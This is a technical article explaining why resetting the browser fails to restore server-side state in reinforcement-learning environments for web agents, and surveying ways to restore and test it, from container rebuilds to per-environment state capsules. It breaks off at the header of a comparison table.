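# Reset, observation and side effects in reinforcement-learning environments for web agents: why resetting the browser does not reset remote services

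## How a web agent's environment works and where its state is kept

A web agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks in a web browser. It receives an instruction, then repeatedly reads the current page and clicks or types something until it finishes or runs out of steps. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Testing works the same way, but without adjusting the model.

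A web agent's environment is everything it interacts with: the browser, the servers behind the pages, and any other services those servers call. A run is one attempt at one task (papers also call it an episode, rollout or trial). Before each run, a reset should return the environment to a specified initial state. This is easy for a board game or a simulated robot, because one program holds the whole state in memory. But a website's state is spread across several machines, some of which may belong to other companies, and the experimenter may control only the browser.

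### The loop of reset and step

Most environments share an interface that the OpenAI Gym library made standard and its successor, Gymnasium, maintains. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines an environment by the observations it can return, the actions it accepts and two operations, `reset` and `step`. Calling `reset` puts the environment into an initial state and begins a run, and calling `step` executes one action. According to the interface's reference page, the Farama Foundation's *Env*, `reset` returns the first observation, and `step` returns the next observation, the reward and two flags that mark the end of a run. The flag "terminated" means the run reached a state that ends the task, in success or failure, and "truncated" means an outside limit, typically a number of steps, cut the run short. After either, the calling program must call `reset` before it can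 start again. In CartPole, a textbook exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, the state is four numbers for positions and velocities, and a reset writes four new ones.

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) applies this interface to a browser. Each task has two functions. The set-up function starts from a blank page, logs in where necessary, creates any records the task needs, opens the starting page and returns the instruction. The validation function runs after every action and returns the reward and a flag for whether the run is over. To do so, it can inspect the page, look up records in a database or read the agent's messages. The library translates each action the model writes, such as a click on element 169, into code that drives the browser. It then collects the new page structure, a screenshot, the list of open tabs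 and any error message, and returns them as the next observation.

The interface assumes that `step` is, as Towers and colleagues put it, "the only mechanism of moving the simulation forward". This is true in CartPole, where the pole does not move while the model computes its next action. But a web server keeps running between steps. Login sessions expire, scheduled jobs start, and a slow request from the previous step may still be in progress.

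### Why training repeats the loop thousands of times

Agents that operate graphical interfaces usually receive a reward of 1 when they complete the task and 0 at every step before that, over runs of 50 to 200 steps (Hu, Liu and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, 2026). This final reward can distinguish useful actions from useless ones only on average over many runs, so training repeats a cycle. *Belayer* (2026) divides the cycle into three stages: the current model produces a batch of runs, a scorer computes a reward for each, and the algorithm updates the model.

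A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also requires several runs of the same task. As Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, set out, it judges each run against the others in its group and so dispenses with a second network that would estimate how well a run ought to have gone. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

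advantage of a run = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that eight runs attempt one task and two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, who train web agents in this way, assign a run's advantage to every step in it. A pointless click in a successful run thus gets the same encouragement as the decisive one, and only further runs can tell the two apart. If all eight runs succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing, as *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) points out.

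In *CUA-Sandbox*, Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 16 tasks at a time with eight runs of each, so every update needed 128 parallel environments. One pass over their 1,600 training instances takes 100 updates and 12,800 runs. The runs are done in parallel because browsers are slow. Savadikar and colleagues found that waiting for pages often took much longer than computing the model's next action. But parallel runs can be usefully compared only if each has its own copy of the same environment. Differences in reward among runs of the same task should come from what the agent did, and the formula has no term for differences between the websites on which the runs began.

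### The environment as a decision process

Researchers describe this set-up mathematically as a partially observable Markov decision process. In the version that Towers and colleagues use, it has these parts:

- The states *S* are all the conditions that the environment can be in, each described completely enough to determine the chances of what happens next.
- The actions *A* are the things that the agent can do, such as clicking, typing or opening a tab.
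- The transition function *T(s, a)* gives the probability of each possible next state when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.
- The observations Ω are what the agent can receive, and the observation function *O(s)* determines which of them it receives in state *s*.
- The reward function *R(s, a, s′)* assigns a number to the move from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*.
- The initial-state distribution μ gives the probability that a run starts in each state.

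In these terms, the interface's reset operation draws a state from μ and returns an observation of it. Its step operation draws the next state from *T*, then returns the reward and an observation of that state.

Savadikar and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues use nearly the same list for language-model agents, but they leave out μ and include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Omitting μ is harmless in a simulator, because the program that defines the states also generates the first one. On a website, someone has to create the initial state by putting particular records on particular machines, and a definition without μ doesn't show that this work is needed.

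A web agent's environment is partially observable. Hu and colleagues count application memory, network state, files and databases as parts of the state that may be hidden from the agent. The agent receives a screenshot, the text recognised in it, the page's structure or its accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. Two different states can give the same observation. A shop's home page may look the same before and after the last lamp is sold, so an identical first page does not prove that two runs started in the same state.

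### One request, from the browser to the database and back

The running example is an online shop that sells a desk lamp and whose database records exactly one in stock. The agent has a customer account with a delivery address and a payment method, and its task is to order the lamp. The scorer gives a reward of 1 if the shop's database contains an order for the lamp from the agent's account, and 0 otherwise.

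Suppose the agent opens the lamp's page. The browser first checks whether it already has a usable copy. If not, it sends a request to the shop's server. The request includes a cookie, a short piece of text that the server gave the browser earlier and that the browser returns with every request. The application server, the program that assembles the shop's pages, uses the cookie to find the session, which is its record of who has logged in and, in many shops, what is in the cart. It then looks for a recent copy of the lamp's name, price and stock in a cache, which is fast temporary storage. If there is none, it queries the database, which returns a row with a stock of one. The server writes these values into a page and sends it to the browser, which builds the page's structure in memory, runs its scripts and draws it. The environment's software then passes a description of the result to the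 agent.

Viewing a page changes little apart from a log entry or a cached copy, but placing an order changes much more. When the agent clicks the order button, the application server records the order, lowers the stock to zero, sends a charge request to a payment company and queues a confirmation email for another program to send. The agent receives only a confirmation page. In a worked example by Yan and colleagues, even a click on "add to cart" involves the session, cache and database, and may start background work.

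### Where the state is kept

The table lists the places that can hold something on which the rest of the run, or the next run, depends.

| Place | What the lamp shop keeps there | Whose machine |
|---|---|---|
| Page memory | a half-completed address form, the variables of the page's scripts | the browser's |
| Browser profile | cookies, local storage, saved copies of files | the browser's |
| Server session | the login and the cart | the shop's |
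| Database and files | products, stock, accounts, orders, invoices | the shop's |
| Caches and search indexes | a stored copy of the lamp's page, the word list behind the search box | the shop's |
| Queues and scheduled jobs | the unsent confirmation email, a nightly job that cancels unpaid orders | the shop's |
| Third-party services | the charge at the payment company, the email once delivered | another company's |
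| Clock | the time that decides whether a session or a discount has expired | every machine has one |

The first two rows are browser state. The remaining rows, except the browser's own clock, are server state, meaning anything held on remote machines, whoever owns them.

These places do not all need the same treatment. Yan and colleagues distinguish authoritative state, such as databases and users' files, from derived state, such as caches and search indexes, which the software can rebuild from the authoritative data. A third class, ephemeral state, consists of temporary resources, such as display connections, which a system can create again. The distinction saves work, but a derived copy can mislead an agent if nobody rebuilds it. For example, a cached page may still show a lamp as available when the database no longer does.

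Resetting the local environment does not undo changes to third-party services. *BunshinRL* (2026), which describes a system for copying whole workspaces during training, says that restoring a workspace cannot undo effects outside it. *Belayer* excludes writable remote services from its recovery guarantee for the same reason. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phones, gives the example of a social media post, which no local procedure can take back. In the lamp shop example, a local reset likewise cannot undo the charge or the delivered email.

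### Kinds of environment

How much of the table an experimenter controls depends on the kind of environment:

- Toy pages, as in the benchmark MiniWoB, are small synthetic pages for exercises such as filling in a form.
- Self-hosted sites, as in WebArena, are complete web applications with their own databases, which researchers run on their own servers.
- Virtual machines, as in OSWorld, contain an entire desktop computer in software, with a browser among its applications.
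- Cloned sites imitate a particular commercial website closely enough for practice, on servers that the experimenter controls.
- Live sites, as in WebVoyager, are the public websites themselves, with real operators and other users.

The benchmark WorkArena falls between these: its tasks run on demonstration copies of a business platform that the vendor, ServiceNow, provides.

### The puzzle of the second run

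Suppose the lamp shop is a self-hosted site with no other customers. In run A, the agent finds the lamp, orders it and earns a reward of 1. The evaluator then closes the browser, deletes its profile and opens a new one with no cookies, stored files or open tabs. The set-up function logs in to the same account and opens the shop's home page, which looks the same as it did at the start of run A. Run B begins with the same model and instruction.

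*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) uses the term separation to mean that earlier runs cannot change the relevant conditions of later ones. A browser without a trace of run A is not enough to ensure this, because the agent in run B can still search for the lamp, open its page and find it sold out.

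## What a browser reset clears, and what a complete initial state must include

The agent in run B found the lamp sold out because the evaluator had reset only the browser. The documentation for Playwright, a library that lets programs control a browser, describes what such a reset removes. Playwright separates tests by running them in different browser contexts. According to its *Isolation* page, a context is equivalent to an incognito-like profile. It has its own cookies, local storage and session storage (data that a page keeps only as long as its tab is open), and it shares none of them with other contexts, even inside one running browser. Contexts take little time to create, so the test runner makes a new one for every test. Programmers could instead clean one context between tests, but Playwright's documentation warns that they easily forget a step and that some traces, such as the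 record of visited links, are impossible to clean up.

An evaluator can also start the browser with an empty user data directory. Playwright's *Authentication* explains that browsers use this folder on disk to store history, cookies, IndexedDB (an in-browser database that a page's scripts can use) and other local state.

Closing the browser may not clear its state. Playwright MCP, a tool through which language-model agents operate a browser, keeps login state, cookies and local storage between sessions by default, whereas Playwright's command-line tool keeps them only in memory. An experimenter who closes and reopens the browser without checking this setting may carry the old state into the next session.

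Resets also deliberately restore some browser state. Logging in before every run is slow, so Playwright lets a program save the cookies and storage of a logged-in context and load them into each new one. The loaded cookie may identify a server session that earlier runs have used, and if the shop keeps carts in sessions, the old cart comes back with the login.

### Why the servers stay as they were

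Let *b* be the browser state and *r* the server state, and let *b₀* and *r₀* be the values that a run should start with. The argument that a browser reset is not enough has three premises:

1. A browser reset replaces *b* with *b₀* and changes nothing that remote machines hold.
2. What the agent observes later, and the reward it earns, depend on *r* as well as on *b*.
3. Closing a browser sends no request that undoes earlier requests.

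A browser reset therefore takes the environment from (*b*, *r*) to (*b₀*, *r*). To reach (*b₀*, *r₀*), a separate step must restore the servers' state, unless earlier runs left it at *r₀*.

Closing the browser can undo a change on a remote service only if a programmer built that in. A page's scripts can send one last message as the page closes, and a shop could use that message to release an item it was holding for the customer. But closing the window doesn't cancel a paid order.

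According to Playwright's documentation, testers who use contexts need not think about the order of their tests. This is correct for browser state, but for tests that change shared server state, the documentation recommends giving each parallel worker a separate account. In its example, one test checks the settings page while another changes a setting. Separate accounts solve this problem because each account has its own settings. They would not help with the lamp, because all customers buy from the same stock.

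### What a fresh browser finds

Whether a record that run A leaves on the server affects run B depends largely on how the server looks it up. A browser reset prevents the effect only if the server needs a cookie, or some other item from the old browser, to find the record.

| Left over from run A | What the server looks it up by | What run B meets in a fresh browser |
|---|---|---|
| Guest's cart | a cookie | an empty cart, while the old one remains on the server |
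| Logged-in customer's cart | the account | the old cart, as soon as the set-up function logs in |
| Stock of zero | the product | a lamp that nobody can order |
| Used voucher code | the code | a refusal at the checkout |
| Count of recent requests | the network address | an earlier refusal for sending too many requests |
| Confirmation email | the recipient's mailbox | an old message beside any new one |

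The guest's cart only appears to be cleared. The new browser sends no cookie, so the shop opens a new session and shows an empty cart, as it did at the start of run A. The old cart is still in the shop's session records, but no browser has the cookie that leads to it. It doesn't affect the lamp task unless the shop reserves stock for items in carts, in which case the agent in run B finds no lamp available until the reservation expires. An agent using an administrator's account to count abandoned carts would also count one too many.

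Two runs can interfere without using the same account or product if a site limits requests by network address. A new browser context normally sends its requests from the same address as the old one. Yan and colleagues ran 128 parallel environments for each training update. If that many environments shared one address, the site would count all their requests toward the same limit.

A browser reset is enough for some other applications, such as a to-do list that saves its entries in local storage and sends nothing to a server. Later observations then depend on the server only in that it must keep delivering the same program files. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten websites that come close to this case. Each is a standalone application of page files and scripts, and every run starts a new browser and loads the task's data into it.

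However, an experimenter cannot tell from an application's appearance where it keeps its data. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes mock websites that imitate well-known commercial ones. These are also self-contained programs that save data in local storage, but a server interface holds state for each session as well. Resetting only one of these could leave old data in the other.

### A definition of a complete reset

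A useful definition should rule out the sold-out lamp without demanding that every log file be empty. One that does this is:

*A reset is complete for a declared set of tasks if, under every policy, the distribution of observations and rewards in a run does not depend on what earlier runs did.*

A policy is any rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has observed so far. In symbols, for every declared task *k*, every policy π and any two histories *h* and *h′* of earlier runs:

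P(o₀, R₁, o₁, …, R_T, o_T | k, π, h) = P(o₀, R₁, o₁, …, R_T, o_T | k, π, h′)

where o₀ is the first observation, and o_t and R_t are the observation and the reward after the *t*-th action.

Whether an initial state is complete depends on the declared tasks, because leftover data matters only to some of them. Orphaned carts don't affect a task to buy a lamp, but they change the result of a task to count abandoned carts. A team's existing reset may therefore no longer be complete when it adds a new task.

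A complete initial state must account for every policy, not only the current agent's, because training changes the agent. For example, a used voucher has no effect while the model never opens the voucher page, but after a hundred updates the model may open that page in every run.

The comparison is between distributions because a website may legitimately behave at random. The shop can shuffle its recommendations at each visit, provided that the probability of each ordering doesn't depend on what happened in earlier runs. But run A's purchase must not affect whether run B's agent sees an order button. If even one policy exposes such a difference, the reset is incomplete.

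The initial state must be independent of history, and its distribution μ must also be the one the designer intended. A reset that always deleted all products would be independent of history, but it would make buying the lamp impossible. In the mock websites of Wang and colleagues, the server interface has a `reset` action that clears a session and loads the application's default data. It does not restore the special data that a set-up script had loaded for the task. An evaluator who relies on this action must load the task's data again, or every run will begin from the same wrong state.

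A program can quickly check whether the stored files are byte-for-byte identical, but this check is not equivalent to the definition. Two copies of a database may contain the same rows in a different physical order, and two server logs will contain different times, without affecting what an agent sees or the reward it receives. The files can also match while relevant state differs elsewhere, such as in the memory of a running server process, in a queue, or at the payment company.

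Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, give an example of state that a file comparison could miss. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, adds faults to websites to test how agents recover. In one shopping task, the first two requests to add an item to the cart report success but add nothing. Software in front of the shop's own program counts these requests and lets the third one through. Yin and colleagues start every run from a fresh backend state. A reset that restored only the shop's data might leave the counter at two, and the next run would then have no fault, even though every product, cart and order matched byte for byte.

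### What to specify besides the data

A restored database contains fixed dates, but the server's clock keeps running. If a lamp has a discount that ends on 31 October, a run in November starts from the same rows but with a higher price. An experimenter can set the server's clock at each reset, or have the set-up function create dates relative to the moment of the reset. The specification should also include the time zone, because "orders placed today" may select different rows on servers in different countries. BreakingWeb includes the time zone in the defaults of every new state. State can also expire during a run. The mock websites of Wang and colleagues delete a session one hour after its last access, so a run paused overnight loses its state.

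Generated identifiers cause a less obvious difference. Many databases number new rows with a counter that does not go back when someone deletes a row. If a clean-up procedure deletes order 1001, the agent in the next run will place order 1002 and see that number on the confirmation page. A scorer that checks for 1001 will then fail a correct run. Yin and colleagues avoid this by not writing literal identifiers into their tasks. Instead, the set-up program records the identifier that the target product receives and passes it to the scorer. The scorer also accepts any value for the time an item entered the cart, because the server sets that value during the run.

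A random seed is the number from which a pseudo-random generator computes its whole sequence. An experimenter who records the seed can regenerate the same product catalogue, but only with the same program. If a new version makes one more random choice before it sets the prices, every later price can change. So a seed without a software version doesn't identify an initial state. The versions of the browser, the web application and the database also matter, because an update can move a button or change how a search ranks its results. Wang and colleagues record the virtual-machine image and the snapshot (a saved copy of the machine's state) in each task's configuration file.

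Background jobs can spoil a reset after it has apparently succeeded. Suppose the lamp shop lowers its stock through a separate program that works through a queue. Run A ends while its job is still in the queue. The reset sets the stock back to one, but two seconds later the program processes the old job and lowers the stock to zero. The specification must therefore list the jobs pending when a run begins, normally none, and the scheduled jobs that may start before it ends.

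### How recent environments build their initial state

CUA-Gym, a training collection by Wang and colleagues, uses state injection. It includes 94 mock web applications, and a set-up script gives each task its own starting data by sending a structured document to a server route. The same mail application can begin with an empty inbox, unanswered threads about a project deadline, or a large backlog, without any change to its code. The server keeps an initial snapshot and a current copy of each session's data, and returns the difference between them to the scorer.

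Whoever writes the set-up script needs to take care, because the action `set` writes the initial snapshot and `set_current` writes only the current one. Wang and colleagues list confusion between the two among the pitfalls they met during development. If a script loads the task's data with `set_current` alone, the initial snapshot lacks those data, and the difference between the snapshots includes the set-up changes as if the agent had made them.

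Each run in CUA-Gym gets a new random session identifier, and every read, write and upload goes to that session's storage. The evaluator can therefore start a new session instead of repairing the old one. The abandoned session resembles the orphaned guest cart, but it can't affect a later run because sessions share no stock, vouchers or accounts. Wang and colleagues achieved this partly by simplifying the mock websites. They removed logins, replaced calls to outside services with changes inside the application, and left out rate limits.

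BreakingWeb generates the initial state from a task identifier and an integer seed. When a session begins, a program creates an empty state with the default currency, time zone and owner's profile, then follows the task's list of construction steps. In one shopping task, the agent must find the cheapest item and put it in the cart. The construction steps for this task add a charging cable at $7.99 and six other electronics products at prices between $15 and $200. According to Yin and colleagues, the same task and seed always produce a byte-identical initial state because all random choices come from a generator that starts from the seed. The server keeps an unchangeable copy of this state for the scorer.

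The benchmark needs this precision because it compares pairs of runs. Each of its 519 tasks runs once on a normal website and once on a website with a deliberate change, such as a misleading product or a failed request. Six agents that read the page as text lost 22.9 percentage points on average when the changes were present. That drop measures the effect of the changes only if the two runs in each pair otherwise started from the same state. If the normal run had left an item in the altered run's cart, that item might have caused part of the drop.

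Chung and colleagues also use seeds in WebStep, a benchmark that records what an agent's clicks accomplish as well as whether the agent succeeds. It has 1,800 tasks, 180 on each of its ten websites. A fixed "world seed" determines the user profiles, catalogues and messages for each task. The program that creates this world ensures exactly one item satisfies the instruction. On many tasks it also adds distractors, which look the same as the target in a list and differ only on their detail pages. Controlling the initial state therefore also controls the task's difficulty, since most agents became considerably less likely to find the right item as distractors increased from one to three.

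A reset can restore an environment exactly without making the agent repeat its actions. Once a run has begun, a WebStep site always responds the same way to the same action in the same state, and Chung and colleagues include the starting configuration in their formal definition of each site. They still cannot guarantee identical runs, because one of their models generates text partly at random, and the companies hosting two others may introduce variation on their own machines.

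Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their websites omit session-dependent state, slow loading and third-party services. On ordinary websites, state from earlier runs accumulates in places like these. WebStep and CUA-Gym are therefore good evidence that designers can build a website to be resettable from the start, but weaker evidence that anyone can make an existing shop resettable.

### Testing a reset

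No finite test can prove that a reset is complete, because the definition covers every policy and every history. But tests can find the common failures, and most tests take little compute compared with a training run.

The most direct way to test a reset is to save the server state after a clean installation, let an agent make changes, reset the environment, save the state again and compare the two. Some fields will differ for harmless reasons, so the comparison has to ignore them. The comparison that CUA-Gym's scorers use, for example, masks volatile fields such as the time an item was last viewed. The evaluator should choose these exceptions carefully. If the shop uses that viewing time to build a list of recently viewed products on its home page, masking it hides a difference that the agent can see.

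A simpler check is to run the scorer after the reset, before the agent acts. Wang and colleagues accept a new task only if its reward is 0 on the initial state and 1 on a state in which the task is complete. They apply this rule when writing tasks, but an evaluator can also check before every run that the initial reward is 0. This would expose the fault in the lamp shop, because run A's order is still in the database and the scorer returns 1 before run B's agent has clicked anything.

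Another test replays a reference run, a fixed sequence of actions known to complete the task. Chung and colleagues derive such a sequence for each task from their model of the website and replay it to check that the site works. To test a reset, the evaluator replays the sequence, resets the environment and replays the sequence again. Both passes should produce equivalent observations and the same reward. After a browser-only reset of the lamp shop, the second pass stops at the product page because there is no lamp left to order. Replay tests everything between the browser and the server, including caches that a database comparison would miss, but only for the pages the sequence visits.

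Changing the order of the tasks can reveal leftover state that nobody thought to look for. The evaluator runs task A before task B in one series and B before A in another, resetting the environment between tasks, and checks whether B's results depend on its position. Fixed scripts are best for this because language-model agents vary from run to run. If an agent succeeds about half the time, detecting a change of ten percentage points takes roughly 390 runs in each order, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. A script that behaves identically each time may show the same fault in two runs.

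The script run before the reset should change as much as the agent's account permits, because a model early in training may click on almost anything, while an ordinary successful run changes only a few records. The script can buy the whole stock, use every voucher, change the delivery address and the site's language, and leave a form half complete. It also helps to wait between the reset and the comparison for longer than the slowest background job takes, so that any old job still in the queue has time to take effect.

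## Ways of restoring server state

Experimenters who run the lamp shop on their own machines can reset its stock to one by replacing the shop's server, restoring a whole machine to a saved state, undoing each change separately, or giving each run its own copy of the data. These methods cover different parts of the state, and a reset takes between about a second and a minute. If one machine did the resets for Yan and colleagues' 12,800 training runs one after another, it would need 3.6 hours at a second per reset, or almost nine days at a minute per reset.

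### Rebuilding the containers

A container is a group of processes with its own files and network address that shares the operating-system kernel of the machine it runs on. Docker, a widely used container program, starts each container from an image, which is a read-only package of files. Any change the processes make goes into a separate writable layer, which Docker deletes along with the container.

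*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) supplies each website as a single Docker image that contains the site's code, its database and all the other software it needs. To reset a site, the experimenter stops and deletes its container, then starts a new one from the original image, which takes from a few seconds to one minute depending on the site. The images don't rely on volumes, which are folders on the host machine that a container can write to and that can survive when the container is deleted. A shop that kept its database in a volume could restart with an item still sold out.

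Rebuilding the container restores the lamp shop's stock, orders, sessions, caches, search index and queued jobs, as long as they are all inside it. It also restarts the server's processes, which clears their memory. It does not reset the clock, which the container shares with its host, or cancel the charge at the payment company.

Replacing the container can also break the agent's login. WebArena logs agents in with saved cookies. If a site keeps its sessions inside the container, a cookie saved after the image was built refers to a session that the new container doesn't have. The set-up function then has to log in again after each reset.

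A container that has started may still be unable to serve pages, because the database has to open its files first. ServiceNow's *Environment Control*, which documents WebArena-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, therefore lists a command that checks a site repeatedly until it is ready, with a limit of 60 seconds in the example. Another command, `cleanup`, removes logs, caches and temporary files. It leaves the order for the lamp in the database, so it can't replace a new container. According to ServiceNow's *Environments*, smaller images with the same content and functions improve reset time. The shopping site's image shrinks from 117 GB to 17.8 GB, and that of GitLab, a site for joint software development, from 155 GB to 34 GB.

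Zhou and colleagues point out that many of their tasks only ask for information and so need no reset. This is true if the agent does only what the task asks. But an agent that has to find the lamp's price can still click the order button, and a complete reset must work for every policy. To save time, an experimenter can compare the database with its original after such a task and rebuild the container only if something has changed.

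BrowserGym automates the rebuilding. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe a routine, `prepare_backend`, that checks the servers' addresses and credentials and then runs whatever reset the benchmark requires. It runs before each new agent's evaluation, not before every task. Resetting for each of WebArena's 812 tasks could take up to 13.5 hours at a minute per reset. Instead, the benchmark's metadata includes a dependency graph that requires certain tasks to run before others so that one task's changes don't disrupt another. The graph limits an evaluation to between two and four tasks at a time, although the software can otherwise run 50 to 100 in parallel on a large server.

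Ordering the tasks can only account for changes that somebody expected. If an agent mistakenly buys the last lamp during the fortieth task, the lamp stays sold out for the remaining 772. Two agents evaluated this way start from identical servers, but after the first task each may be working on servers changed by its own earlier actions. Ordering also does not help a training algorithm such as GRPO, which needs several runs of the same task from the same state.

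### Snapshots of a whole machine

The program that runs a virtual machine can save the machine's disk, and optionally its memory, to a file called a snapshot. The desktop benchmark OSWorld, which has 369 tasks, restores a snapshot before each run and then carries out the task's set-up steps, such as copying in a file or opening a document. After the run, an evaluator inspects the machine's state.

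A snapshot that includes memory restores running programs to the state they were in when the experimenter saved the machine. Half-completed forms are still open, and a web server still has its cached pages and counters. Rebuilding a container does not restore this state, because its programs start from the beginning.

However, a snapshot covers only what is inside the machine. Restoring it also restores the lamp shop's stock if the shop's server and database run there. If the machine contains only the browser, as when an OSWorld task visits a public website, restoring the snapshot resets the browser's state but the lamp remains sold out. When a machine resumes from memory, its clock may also at first show the time when the experimenter saved the snapshot. Once the machine corrects its clock, a login session from last month expires immediately.

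Snapshots of complete desktops are slow to prepare and use a lot of memory. Yan and colleagues ran eight environments at once with OSWorld's conventional Docker-based set-up and measured about 21 seconds of preparation, and 2.6 GiB of memory per environment.

### Undoing changes one at a time

Neither method works if the experimenter cannot replace the server. WorkArena's tasks, for example, run on ServiceNow's machines, which a benchmark program can't delete. Each task therefore has a set-up function that creates a temporary user account and the records the task needs. A teardown function deletes them afterwards, along with the record the agent was supposed to create. This takes only a few requests and works on any server where the experimenter has permission to delete records.

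But the teardown function can delete only what its programmer anticipated. Any unrequested record the agent creates stays on the server unless the function searches for it. The function may never start if the run crashes, and some changes cannot be reversed exactly.

Database researchers met this last problem in the 1980s. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. Long transactions can force others to wait, so Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). A saga divides one long transaction into shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect on its own. For each step Tᵢ, a programmer writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If the saga fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

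T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating transaction cancels the meaning of a step, but it need not return the database to its earlier state. The lamp order shows the difference:

| Step | Compensation | What run B can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: take the lamp out of stock | put it back | a stock of one |
| T₂: record the order | mark the order as cancelled | a cancelled order in the account's history |
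| T₃: charge the card | refund the charge | a charge and a refund on the card statement |
| T₄: send the confirmation email | send a cancellation email | two messages in the mailbox |

Cancelling the order works well for a real shop, since the customer gets the money back and someone else can buy the lamp, but it is inadequate for an experiment because only the stock returns to its initial value. The scorer may also count the cancelled order and return a reward of 1 before run B begins.

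Deleting the order's row from the database solves the scorer's problem but leaves the email. The shop's mail program has already sent a message containing the lamp's name and the order number to the customer's mail server, which stored its own copy with no link to the database row. Run B's agent can therefore open the mailbox and read that its lamp is on the way. If run B's task is to order the lamp only if nobody has already done so, the agent may reasonably stop without ordering it.

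The teardown function may also run too early. If it deletes the row while the email job is still in the queue, the mail program may fail to find the order, or it may send the message anyway from details saved in the job. The experimenter can avoid this by having the shop use a test mail server and a fake payment company that belong to the environment. A reset can then empty the test mailbox along with everything else.

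Garcia-Molina and Salem also accepted that other transactions may see the effects of a saga's completed steps before the system compensates for them. On a shared server, a parallel run could therefore find the lamp sold out and give up before a teardown function restores the stock.

### Copying only what changes

Replacing the whole server avoids the need to list every change, but it is slow with ordinary containers because they copy a whole file when a process first changes any part of it. Docker's file storage leaves the image untouched and puts the copy in the container's writable layer. If a database keeps its products in a file of several gigabytes, changing the lamp's stock from one to zero copies the whole file.

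Copy-on-write at the level of blocks, the small units into which a disk is divided, needs far fewer resources. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses it to run WebArena's websites for training. The system runs the sites in Incus, another container program, on file systems that can share individual blocks. The experimenter installs the shop once, and each run's new container initially shares that installation's blocks. When the agent orders the lamp, the file system writes the changed data to new blocks that only that container uses. To reset, the experimenter discards the container and creates another from the unchanged installation, which restores the same state as rebuilding a Docker container.

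Lu and colleagues compared the two kinds of container for WebArena's shopping site on a machine with 1,024 GiB of memory:

- Launching a container took 1.78 seconds on average with WebServ and 8.96 seconds with Docker.
- Each container used 28 MiB of additional storage with WebServ and 6.78 GiB with Docker.
- Memory use was slightly higher with WebServ, at 1.74 GiB against 1.63 GiB.

By these figures, 128 parallel environments would need about 3.5 GiB of storage instead of 868 GiB. Measurements by Yan and colleagues on different hardware support the figures for Docker. A new container took 12.3 seconds to launch and used 6.6 GiB. Their comparison also includes WebServ, but its values exactly match those of Lu and colleagues, so they are probably not a second measurement.

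Some of the paper's other claims are stronger than its measurements support. Lu and colleagues describe start-up as "sub-second", but it averaged 1.78 seconds. Their introduction gives Docker's start-up time as about one minute, nearly seven times what they measured. They also mention thousands of parallel runs on a single host. At 1.74 GiB each, a thousand containers would need about 1,700 GiB of memory, more than the test machine had. Their lower figure of over 200 containers on one host would fit easily in its memory.

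Lu and colleagues also used WebServ for training, with at most 512 environments across four machines. Each update used 200 runs and took about 12 minutes. Reinforcement learning raised a four-billion-parameter model's success rate from 54.1% to 57.3% on 110 selected WebArena tasks. Resets of this kind are therefore fast enough for training, but how much they contributed to learning is unknown because there was no matching training run without them.

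### Private state over shared programs

Every WebServ container still runs its own web server and database program, so it needs a lot of memory. The programs are the same in every run, and only the data they read and write differ. Yan and colleagues' CUA-Sandbox therefore lets many environments share the same running programs and gives each one a private "state capsule".

The capsule treats the three classes of state differently. For authoritative state, such as the lamp's stock and the orders, it keeps only the changes from a shared, unchangeable original. What environment *i* reads from resource *k* is

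V(i, k) = b(k) ⊕ δ(i, k)

where b(k) is the original, δ(i, k) contains the environment's own changes, and ⊕ means laying the changes over the original. If run A has bought the lamp, δ contains a stock of zero for run A. Run B has no such entry and reads one from the original. For derived state, such as the cached product page and the search index, each environment has a separate storage area, whose contents the system copies or rebuilds, whichever is cheaper. It creates ephemeral state, such as temporary connections between programs, anew when it activates the capsule.

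Each request must then reach the right capsule. The system attaches the environment's identity to every action and uses a table to find the matching database branch, session and cache. Background jobs that the action starts inherit the same identity, so the job that sends run A's confirmation email reads run A's order.

A reset replaces the capsule while the shared programs keep running. It has four steps, and their order matters:

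1. Freeze: the system stops accepting new requests for this environment.
2. Drain: it waits for requests and background jobs already in progress to finish.
3. Stage: it prepares a clean capsule with a new database branch, session, caches and connections, and checks that all of them are ready.
4. Publish: it switches the environment to the new capsule in a single step and increases its generation number by one.

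If staging fails, the environment keeps its old capsule. Each request carries the generation number under which it started, and the system rejects requests with outdated numbers to protect the new capsule. A leftover stock job can't affect the new capsule because it either finishes during the drain, when it can change only the old capsule, or arrives later and is rejected.

To test this order, Yan and colleagues ran 100 stress trials of the full procedure and compared them with switching capsules directly. In every trial, direct switching published the new capsule while requests were still in progress and mixed two generations of state. The full procedure did neither. The trials were designed to provoke the fault, so they do not measure how often it would happen in ordinary training.

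#### What sharing saves

Yan and colleagues compared eight parallel environments on each of three benchmarks. One of them, VisualWebArena, extends WebArena with tasks that depend on images, and for this benchmark the paper gives two different sets of results. Each cell shows Docker's value, then that of CUA-Sandbox and the improvement:

| Benchmark | Environments completed per second | Memory per environment (MiB) | Added storage per environment (MiB) |
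|---|---|---|---|
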